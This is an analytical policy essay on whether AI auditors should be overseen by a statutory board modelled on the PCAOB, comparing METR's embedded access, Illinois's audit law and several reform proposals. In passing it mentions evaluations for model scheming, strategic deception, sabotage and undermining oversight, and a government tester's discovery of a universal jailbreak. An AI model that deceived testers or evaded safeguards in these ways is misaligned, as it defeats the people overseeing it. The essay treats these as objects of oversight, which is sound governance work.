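# A statutory oversight board for AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

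## Why financial auditors are inspected, and what AI auditors do today

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the American body that oversees and inspects the firms that audit listed companies and securities brokers. Congress created it in 2002, after huge accounting frauds at two companies that shared an auditor. Developers of advanced AI now bring in outsiders to test their models and safety practices, and Illinois will require the largest developers to be audited every year from 2028. No public authority yet inspects these outsiders' work, and several researchers and policy groups have proposed a board modelled on the PCAOB to do so. Whether such a board would suit AI auditing depends first on how closely the problems with AI audits resemble those with financial audits.

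### What a reader can learn from an audit report

An audit is an outside examination of claims that a company makes about itself. In a financial audit, those claims are the annual accounts, which the company's managers prepare. The auditor compares the accounts with accounting rules and gives an opinion on whether they present a fair picture. To do this, the auditor works out where errors are most likely and would be largest, and tests samples of transactions rather than all of them. The auditor also writes to banks and customers to confirm balances, and tests the company's internal controls, such as a rule that two people must approve each payment. The auditor records the plan, tests, evidence and judgements in an engagement file, but publishes only the opinion.

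That opinion runs to a few pages of largely standard wording. A firm that skipped half its tests can issue almost the same text as one that did them all carefully. The engagement file would show the difference, but it stays confidential because it is full of the client's business secrets. A careless auditor can also be right for years by luck, because most companies keep roughly honest accounts. Economists call an audit a credence good because the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it.

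The company under audit, the auditee, also pays the auditor's fee and can hire someone else next year. An auditor who insists that the reported profits are too high may lose the client. If the auditor gives way, investors bear the loss, though they had no part in the discussion. But investors can sue an auditor that approves false accounts, and the firm can lose the reputation that makes its opinions worth buying. Before 2002, the profession's defenders relied heavily on reputation, arguing that a large firm with thousands of clients would never risk its name for one of them.

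### Enron, WorldCom and the end of self-regulation

Arthur Andersen risked its reputation over its audit of Enron, an energy trading company in Houston. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, with revenue of more than $9 billion in 2001. Enron had paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* attributes the audit's failure to those fees, saying Andersen looked away so as not to upset a valuable client. That motive is a widely shared inference from the recorded fees. The argument that concern for its reputation would keep Andersen honest treated the firm as a single decision-maker. It sounded safe because Enron's fees were little more than half of one per cent of the firm's revenue, but the partners in Houston made the decisions about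 Enron's accounts, and for them it was a career-making client.

Enron had used partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had destroyed Enron papers as the company came under investigation, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. (The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.) Ten days after the verdict, WorldCom, a telecommunications company that Andersen had also audited, disclosed that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments. WorldCom's internal auditors had found the false entries.

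Until then the accounting profession had largely policed itself. From the late 1970s its trade body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), ran a peer review system in which each firm that audited listed companies had another firm review its work every three years. The largest firms reviewed one another, and none of them ever failed. Deloitte & Touche gave Andersen a clean report weeks after Enron's bankruptcy. A panel called the Public Oversight Board supervised the reviews, but it could not punish anyone and the profession funded it. In 2000 the profession refused to fund special reviews that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, had requested.

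Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the Senate passed by 99 votes to none and President George W. Bush signed on 30 July 2002. The Act barred audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. The audited company still pays the auditor, however. To counter the incentive that remained, Congress set up the PCAOB, a nonprofit corporation under the SEC's supervision, and gave it four functions.

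- Registration: no firm may audit a listed company unless it has registered with the PCAOB.
- Standards: the PCAOB writes the rules on how auditors must plan, carry out and report an audit.
- Inspection: PCAOB staff open the engagement files of selected audits and examine the firm's quality control system, the policies by which it makes sure that its audits meet the standards.
- Discipline: the PCAOB investigates violations and can fine, suspend or bar firms and individual accountants.

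Inspection most directly addresses the reader's problem. An investor cannot see the engagement file, and publishing it would expose the client's secrets. An inspector can read the file in confidence and then report on whether the auditor did the work.

### What AI auditors examine

An AI auditor is an outside person or firm that checks an AI developer's systems, practices or safety claims against stated criteria. Few of those who do this work on the most advanced models call themselves auditors, preferring "evaluator" or "assessor". Many of them choose their own tests, whereas a financial auditor starts from accounting rules that somebody else has written. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the outside teams use their own methods to assess a particular capability.

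The most familiar kind of AI audit is testing a model before its release. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of how long the model could work on its own, whether it would deceive people or undermine their oversight, whether it could plan laboratory biology, and how well it could attack computer systems. Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. In July 2026, it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions, according to its *Scheming research*.

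A test of one model before release reveals little about what a developer does with the stronger models it uses only internally. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has therefore begun to assess whole companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers). They also supplied non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically rather than tie it to product launches, which makes it more like an annual audit than a product test.

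Commercial firms that audit AI come from computer security and accounting. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes a joint service that the AICPA and a company called AIUC recently announced. The service combines SOC 2, an established examination of a technology company's security controls, with a certificate for AI agents that involves technical testing and a retest every quarter. Avani Desai has a commercial interest in the subject because she heads Schellman, which sells AI assessments, but her account of the two professions is still useful. Technical evaluators know how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to test governance, internal controls and the evidence for both. She argues that neither background qualifies a person to assess everything about an AI system.

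Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses both. Its evaluators in late 2026 include METR, the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

### Who chooses the assessor, and who can cut the report

METR's access at Anthropic is the most extensive so far. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every leading developer host outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, put the proposal into effect for METR. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported. METR publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to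 publish.

Anthropic says the arrangement lets it answer publicly for its safety decisions without releasing information that would help malicious actors or that is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Outsiders see all of this information and can pass on their evidence and conclusions without revealing the secrets. Anthropic expects them, among other things, to have expertise in testing advanced models and to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the developer or depending on it financially or operationally.

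OpenAI too says that it sets up the outside assessments and gives the assessors early versions of its models. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR first prepared a private report for each participating developer. The developers then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version.

Anthropic chooses the assessor, grants it access and can redact its report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, shows how much redaction matters. It studied how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings relied on the missing material. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk,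 but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

That reason may well be sound, and METR did more for its readers than a financial auditor does by listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to read it. Readers cannot check whether METR drew the right conclusion from that evidence. Investors cannot check an audit opinion either. In 2002 Congress gave inspectors the right to read financial auditors' files in confidence, but nobody has a comparable right to read METR's.

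AI auditors are funded differently, at least the nonprofits. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. An assessor with that much money from other sources does not need the auditee's fee. Tech Policy Press calls philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient for funding AI assessments, which is a fair concern for the field as a whole but less pressing for METR this year. However, METR's best work still depends on access that only the developers can give, and a developer that disliked a report could offer less of it next time. This pressure resembles that of a fee, but a rule against financial interests would not address it.

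*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), a blog post written a month before the October announcement, argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The evidence of closeness is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to stand aside under the independence rules for accountants. These ties do not show that anyone softened a finding, and METR's open statement about the redactions is some evidence that nobody did. The point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei and Anthropic both compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners are there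 by law and the bank can neither choose nor remove them, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

A good assessment also requires more than access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told TechCrunch that the evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. Tests are especially hard to repeat when they are run inside one company, on an unreleased model, with tools outsiders do not have.

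### The audits that Illinois will require

All of this has been voluntary. Illinois changed that for the largest developers on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. California and New York had already passed similar disclosure laws, but neither requires a yearly audit.

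The Act applies to developers of "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit requirement applies only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a safety framework and update it every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what the framework must cover, including how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company.

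The auditor checks whether the company follows that framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. The developer hires the auditor, who must be qualified and independent and may have no financial interest in the developer. According to an overview of the Act by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive both. Carahsoft also reports that only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. MS Law Group describes a narrower publication rule, under which the public gets the summary and the regulators get the redacted report. If that reading is right, the public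 will see less of these audits than it now sees of METR's.

Commentators also differ on when the Act takes effect. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027, and Cooley (2026) gives 1 January 2028. Carahsoft gives both dates, with incident reporting beginning in 2027 and yearly audits in 2028, which probably explains the difference.

The Act may achieve less than Cooley suggests in describing a possible next phase of AI regulation, in which outsiders verify what companies have so far only disclosed, for two reasons. First, the auditor measures the company against a framework that the company wrote, so a developer that promises little can pass easily, and promising more raises the risk of failing. Financial audits avoid this because companies do not write their own accounting rules. Second, the Act brings back the conditions of 2001. The auditee selects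 and pays the auditor, the public sees a redacted report at best, and the audit rules that LegiScan lists cover access, reporting, record retention and publication, but not supervision of the auditors. The ban on financial interests would stop an auditor from holding the developer's shares, but any auditor whom the developer pays would still have an interest in keeping the client.

### The White House Accord

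On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces its main terms.

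Each company undertakes to put four layers of control in place:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
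- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the company's teams and from the internal and external auditors.

The accord resembles the way American listed companies have organised their financial reporting since Sarbanes-Oxley. It includes internal controls, an internal audit department, an outside auditor and an audit committee, but no equivalent of the PCAOB.

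It also barely defines the outside assessor's job. Desai points out that the signatories did not settle who is qualified, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. In her example, an assessor who helped to design the controls under review agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Stricter rules on qualifications would bring business to accredited firms like hers, so her remedies deserve some caution, but the published commitment on outside assessors supports her reading because it contains no such definitions. The phrase "operating as intended" leaves another gap, because an assessor could confirm that a control works as designed without asking whether it is strong enough for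 the danger.

No one has the power to enforce the promise either. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories wrote that it may make sense in time to turn the four steps into laws and regulations.

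The accord and the Illinois Act currently create demand for assessors without settling who should judge their work. Desai wants the companies that signed the accord to set expectations for minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality review. Those companies would then decide what counts as a competent and independent audit of themselves. Even before 2002, the accounting profession did not give audited companies that role. It left the job to other auditors, who still gave Andersen a clean report.

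## Proposals for a board to oversee AI auditors

Researchers proposed an oversight board for algorithm auditors before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared thirteen audit systems, in fields including organic food, children's toys, nursing homes and company accounts, for lessons on auditing algorithms. They were concerned with algorithms that screened tenants, sifted job applicants and flagged families to child welfare agencies. Later proposals deal with the most advanced AI models and differ on whom a new body should oversee.

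### The first proposals

Raji and colleagues argue that an outside audit may work no differently from an internal one when the company picks the auditor, pays the fee, limits the access and can ignore the result. They give the example of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. HireVue commissioned an outside audit and controlled its scope. The auditor reviewed the company's documents on a single assessment and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the findings had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

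Companies in other industries often choose and pay their auditors too. But in every such third-party system in the comparison, a recognised body must first accredit the auditor, confirming its competence. AI auditing had no such requirement.

Raji and colleagues cited the PCAOB's experience in proposing an audit oversight board, either inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. The board would monitor auditors and set the scope and standards of their work. It could discipline auditors who broke the rules, require companies to change auditors periodically, and forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they audit. It might also vet auditors before they gained access to confidential systems. Financial auditors have little need for such vetting, because a listed company that withholds its books from its auditor will not get a clean opinion.

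Raji and colleagues did not say who should sit on the board or fund it, and deliberately left open whether legislation or self-regulation should create it. They went further on auditors' fees than Congress had in 2002, seeing significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. Part of their evidence is a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when paid from a common pool than when paid by the firms they inspected.

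On its *Financial Assurance* page, NTIA, the U.S. Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications policy, includes PCAOB-like oversight boards among the ideas it drew from public comments.

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) worry that AI systems change too quickly for fixed standards. In less than a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, the ability to read images and an image generator, so a safety standard written for the first version would no longer fit the last. They argue that fixed standards do harm because rival sets multiply and nobody is responsible for withdrawing obsolete ones. They propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that would issue guidance as new questions come up. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting rules, already works this way.

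Manheim and colleagues propose a board run by people who develop auditing methods and carry out audits, with cooperation from regulators and AI companies. They also want people harmed by AI systems to have a say, and specialist working groups to cover uses such as medicine and policing. They suggest that auditors report serious failures even if the developer has since fixed them, and that the confidentiality agreement between auditor and developer be public. Both practices would help readers of today's assessments.

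The board could not make anyone follow this advice. Manheim and colleagues describe its output as guidance rather than regulation, and name no funder and no penalties. An auditor that ignored the board would risk only its reputation, and that risk was not enough to restrain Andersen's partners in Houston. The board's membership is also a weakness. Manheim and colleagues warn that industry capture of AI standards would be disastrous, yet a board of practising auditors would look rather like the accounting profession's self-regulation before 2002.

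### An "auditor of auditors"

The closest copy of the PCAOB comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, to examine the safety and security of the leading AI companies with deep access to confidential information. Above the auditors they would put a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". Some of the paper's 48 authors work at METR and Apollo Research, whose own assessments such a body would presumably inspect. (Authorship does not imply that each of them endorses every claim.)

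The government would give final approval to the body's standards, much as the SEC does for the PCAOB. The body would accredit auditors, check whether they meet the standards and publish analysis of the market. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, impose fines or refer serious cases to other authorities. As a nonprofit outside the civil service, it could also pay more than the government does, which would help it compete with AI companies for the same specialists.

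Brundage and colleagues leave the method of inspection to further work but suggest that a second auditor with equivalent access might repeat the first one's audit. They also imagine a public tracker showing each developer's stated policies, its lead auditor and the latest conclusions. The oversight body could settle disputes over what a developer may redact from an audit report. Anthropic now makes that decision itself, within limits it has agreed with METR.

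The board's membership would differ from the PCAOB's. A significant share would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments would have the power to appoint and remove members. Money would come from "diverse funding sources", which Brundage and colleagues do not list. They want to stop any one government or industry from capturing the board, and they hope that several countries will endorse its standards.

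International appointments would reduce the risk of capture but make enforcement harder. The PCAOB can punish a foreign audit firm because companies need a registered auditor to gain access to American securities markets under American law. A body answering to several governments would need each of them to pass a law making its decisions binding, and a developer could concentrate its business wherever the law was weakest. Brundage and colleagues suggest that standards could vary between jurisdictions, which would make agreement easier but give developers more reason to seek out the most lenient one.

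Brundage and colleagues accept that such laws may take time. Until then, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reports on audit quality, published at least every quarter. The reports would cover whether an audit describes its methods well enough for someone with similar access to repeat it, and whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Customers and insurers could then press developers to hire better auditors. Brundage and colleagues expect this pressure to reach its limits, and it would have little effect on a developer with no outside customers.

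### Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer

Companies choose their own auditors in the PCAOB's system and in the one that Brundage and colleagues propose. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, instead proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and then assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the auditors, partly to give new audit firms a steady income.

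An auditor in this system could report unfavourable findings without losing the next contract, because the client would not award it. The environmental trial in Raji and colleagues' review supports at least the payment part of the design. Its results may not fully apply to AI audits, since a pollution reading is easier to verify than a judgement about whether a model is deceiving its testers. Assigning auditors also achieves little where only one or two organisations have the expertise, as may be true for biological risks.

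A larger weakness is that the fees are voluntary. A developer that expected an unfavourable audit could stay out, and careful companies would pay for a system that did not cover careless ones. Listed companies, by contrast, must be audited.

Tech Policy Press had earlier published a plan for a similar pooled fund. To qualify, independent assessors would need a record of adversarially testing AI systems and strong internal security. An intermediary would run the fund, because rival companies that manage money jointly can face antitrust problems. The precedent was the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute initially operated independently. The Federation's proposal adds the assignment of auditors and a federal role.

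Garcia and Siegel Singh want the government to oversee private auditors partly because they expect federal agencies to become less able to do neutral technical work themselves. They blame two Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, and *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) strengthened the president's power to dismiss agency heads. This argument is a slightly awkward one for a federal clearinghouse, which would face the same political pressure when deciding which auditors to accredit and where to send them.

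### Overseeing developers directly

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. His Standards Body would test AI models itself, together with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories. He models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, funded by the securities industry, that polices brokerages under the SEC's supervision.

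The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would provide most of the funding, since the board would need highly paid staff and a great deal of computing power. The board would set thresholds on several benchmarks, and any model that reached them would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The models would be tested for cyber and biological capabilities and for attempts to deceive or to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If the danger seemed great enough, the board could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

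Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Within a week, Kahn (2026) reported growing support in *A FINRA for AI?*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a stronger body, a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration with the power to block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

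Brokerages are an example of how direct oversight can be combined with oversight of auditors. FINRA examines the brokerage itself, including its dealings with customers. The brokerage also hires an accountant to audit its annual accounts, and the PCAOB inspects that accountant's work. The PCAOB can punish only the accountant, not the brokerage, which FINRA can punish.

Suppose a developer says its new model will not help anyone make a dangerous virus. Hassabis's Standards Body would test the model, and under the mandatory version a failure would keep it off the American market. A board modelled on the PCAOB would leave the testing to the developer's auditor. The board's inspectors would later review the engagement file to check how hard the auditor had tried to get past the model's refusals, whether the developer had withheld anything, and whether the evidence supported the auditor's conclusion.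 If the audit was poor, the board would penalize the auditor, but by then the model might have been in use for months.

Direct oversight can therefore act sooner. It also costs more, because the body has to test every frontier model, whereas a board that inspects auditors can sample their work. The officials who supervise a direct tester may also be the only people who check its tests. Hassabis gives third-party auditors a supporting role, helping with assessments and designing new benchmarks. The Standards Body would then be judging work that its own decisions relied on.

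Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) responded for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They write that three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They think a FINRA-style body could work but that industry funding endangers it. They compare it to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving public members a majority on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues note continuing worries that these members' interests can drift.

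They would divide the work into three parts and fund each separately:

- Only neutral money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that maintains AI benchmarks.
- Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. One possible pairing is RAND, which has experience of classified research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specialises in civil rights.

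Developers would have to commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either one. Access would include models they use only internally. Allied governments and public-interest groups would have reserved seats.

Some of this advice also applies to a board that oversees auditors. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A board entitled to read every AI auditor's engagement files would attract spies for the same reason. The PCAOB holds companies' commercial secrets, but it has never had to protect files that explain how to defeat a biological model's safeguards.

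### An independent author for the standards

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects to any AI regulator that the president controls. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that since *Trump v. Slaughter* every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. He also objects to the Treasury's version of a FINRA for AI, which would report to a Treasury official. His objection also applies to a direct copy of the PCAOB, because the SEC appoints the PCAOB's members.

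Gadinis would have an independent board write a standard for AI developers and have auditors check that each developer follows it. He thinks the board could draw on procedures the companies already have. Microsoft's internal reviewers of sensitive uses, for example, have handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once refused to allow real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But outsiders cannot tell whether such procedures operate as described. California had just moved to register AI auditors through AB 1405, but in Gadinis's view they still lacked a written standard to inspect against.

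One proposal bases its design on the history of international accounting rules. In 1973 the accounting profession set up a committee in London to write them, and for about 25 years it operated as a club. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it, with full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no power over its rules. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the use of these rules.

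This is a good answer to a weakness in the Illinois Act, under which each developer writes the framework that its auditor checks. But Gadinis overstates the case when he says that accounting solved this exact problem fifty years ago. The United States had an independent standards board, FASB, from 1973 and many auditors, but it still needed the PCAOB after Enron.

### How the powers compare

The table sets each proposal beside the PCAOB. The last column shows which bodies would decide who audits which company.

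| Body | Register or accredit auditors | Set standards | Inspect files | Sanction auditors | Assign auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | Yes | Yes, for audits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Raji and colleagues | Accreditation, preferably by a professional body | Yes, for audits | Would monitor auditors; method left open | Yes | Favoured, by a regulator or accreditation body |
| Manheim and colleagues | Favour certification; name no certifier | Guidance only | No | No | No |
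| Brundage and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with government approval | Yes | Yes | No |
| Federation of American Scientists | Yes | Yes, minimum standards for auditors | General oversight of audit firms | Not among its four main recommendations | Yes |
| Hassabis | No | Yes, for testing models | No; tests models itself | No; could keep models off the market | No |
| Gadinis | No | Yes, for developers | Not in the accounting boards he follows | Not in the accounting boards he follows | No |

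Only Brundage and colleagues propose a full copy of the PCAOB, with its four functions in one body under government oversight. Raji and colleagues come close, but they would probably leave accreditation to a separate organisation and do not say how the board would monitor auditors. The clearinghouse would oversee auditors, as the PCAOB does, and would also have a power that Congress withheld from the PCAOB. Manheim and colleagues and Gadinis both follow the accounting standard-setters, but Manheim and colleagues' body would write rules for audits, while Gadinis's would write rules for developers. Hassabis's model comes from a different branch of financial regulation.

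### The case against a board

The most practical objection is that the board would have hardly any auditors to oversee. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a column in an accounting trade publication, complains that the Illinois Act requires an audit from a profession that does not exist. The PCAOB inherited a large profession with long-established rules for accounts and audits. AI auditing has only a few specialist organisations and, according to Nguyen and colleagues, no settled science. Benchmarks become inadequate as models improve, testers do not report the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate can become misleading as soon as the developer changes the system.

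A board that wrote detailed rules under these conditions might lock in immature methods. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger. Rigid standards can turn an audit into box-ticking, and legally requiring more audits than competent auditors can carry out encourages them to cut corners. A small market would also weaken the board's main threat, suspension. If only two organisations could test for biological risks, suspending one would remove half the capacity the law depended on, so the board would hesitate to do it.

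Supporters of independent assessment reply that the field exists but lacks money. Panellists took this view at an event described in the *Congressional Briefing* of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI. The panel included people who work in the field and would benefit from more funding, though recent assessments by METR and Apollo support their claim that the field exists. Nguyen and colleagues have doubts about measurement but say that the open questions are no reason to delay. They would label early results as provisional, and would rather certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring than its score on one day.

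The objection is stronger against detailed standards than against inspection. An inspector can check whether an auditor ran the tests its report describes, or whether the developer refused access to half of what the auditor requested, without a settled science of AI risk. Illinois will require audits from 2028 whether or not the science has matured. If a board takes years to establish, waiting for the profession to develop fully will leave the first few rounds of compulsory audits uninspected.

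Another objection is that public testers could do the work themselves. Gadinis, who opposes a federal regulator, nevertheless gives the good example of Britain's AI Security Institute. This government body tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a universal jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards that works across many kinds of request) and published the result. Public inspectors already examine American nursing homes and clinical trials. A government tester takes no fee from the developer, so it would not have the conflict of interest that the PCAOB was meant to counter.

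Raji and colleagues thought in 2022 that AI auditing needed far more scale, expertise and agility than government agencies had. The British institute shows that a government can build the expertise, at least for testing models. Scale is harder to achieve, since public inspectors in Raji and colleagues' comparison responded to complaints or signs of risk more often than they examined everyone. Brundage and colleagues also do not want to rely entirely on governments' technical capacity, and Gadinis fears political control of the results.

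Government testers also make mistakes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, regularly tested facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. After outside researchers published the Gender Shades audit, the agency measured those differences and found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. Government testing would reduce the need for private auditors and for a board to inspect them. But tests before release would not replace the yearly audits of company procedures that Illinois has assigned to private auditors.

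Critics can also argue that a board would entrench the firms already in the market. Large accounting and consulting firms can afford registration, compliance staff and inspections more easily than a university laboratory or a small nonprofit. Raji and colleagues found substantial evidence that occupational licensing reduces the supply of services, and much weaker evidence that it improves their quality. Several studies found that changes to accountants' licensing requirements had no meaningful effect on their quality, and stricter licensing of dentists did not improve patients' average results. Partly for that reason, Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation through a professional organisation, and would open it to journalists, law firms and public-interest groups.

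Developers face a similar risk, since a large company can absorb the cost of an audit that a start-up cannot. Desai warns that assurance too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps in the market, and wants requirements to match the risks. Most current proposals reduce this risk by concentrating on frontier developers. Hassabis exempts start-ups and academic groups whose models fall below his thresholds. Even so, he expects the "Frontier Lab" designation to carry prestige, and he would have the leading developers fund the body and, at first, help design its tests. A newcomer that crossed the threshold would then face tests that its established rivals had helped design.

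Brundage and colleagues propose tiers of accreditation for auditors, with specialist endorsements so that a small group expert in cybersecurity need not qualify in everything. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work under an accredited lead auditor. That would keep small specialists in business, but it might leave them as subcontractors to the large firms, which would hold the client relationship and sign the report. The Federation's clearinghouse addresses this problem more directly because it could assign some audits to qualified newcomers. A developer choosing its own auditor has little reason to hire a newcomer, particularly when investors and regulators already recognise a larger firm's name.

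## Registration and licensing of auditors

An oversight board needs to know who the auditors are before it can inspect them. The PCAOB requires firms to register, which almost any accounting firm can do. California will register AI auditors in a similar way from 2029, under a law it has already passed. A bill in Congress would go further by requiring auditors of the largest AI developers to obtain a licence, which the government could refuse if it doubted their independence or methods.

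### How a firm registers with the PCAOB

An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it issues an audit report on a listed company or a broker-dealer (a business that trades securities for clients or for itself), or plays a "substantial role" in another firm's audit. A firm plays a substantial role if its work makes up at least 20 per cent of the main auditor's hours or fees, or if it does most of the audit work on a subsidiary with at least 20 per cent of the client's assets or revenues (PCAOB, 2024). The substantial-role rule matters most in international audits, where a firm in New York may sign the report while an affiliate abroad checks a large subsidiary. In 2007 the SEC charged 69 audit firms and partners with issuing reports without registration.

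The firm applies online on Form 1, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act prescribes much of the form's content. The firm names the listed companies it audited in the past year and those it expects to audit in the current one, with the fees each paid for auditing and other services. It describes its quality control policies, lists the accountants who work on its audits, and discloses any criminal, civil or disciplinary proceedings connected with an audit. As a condition of registration, it must also consent to produce documents and testimony whenever the PCAOB requests them, and obtain the same consent from its staff. A firm that later refuses to hand over an engagement file breaches that condition.

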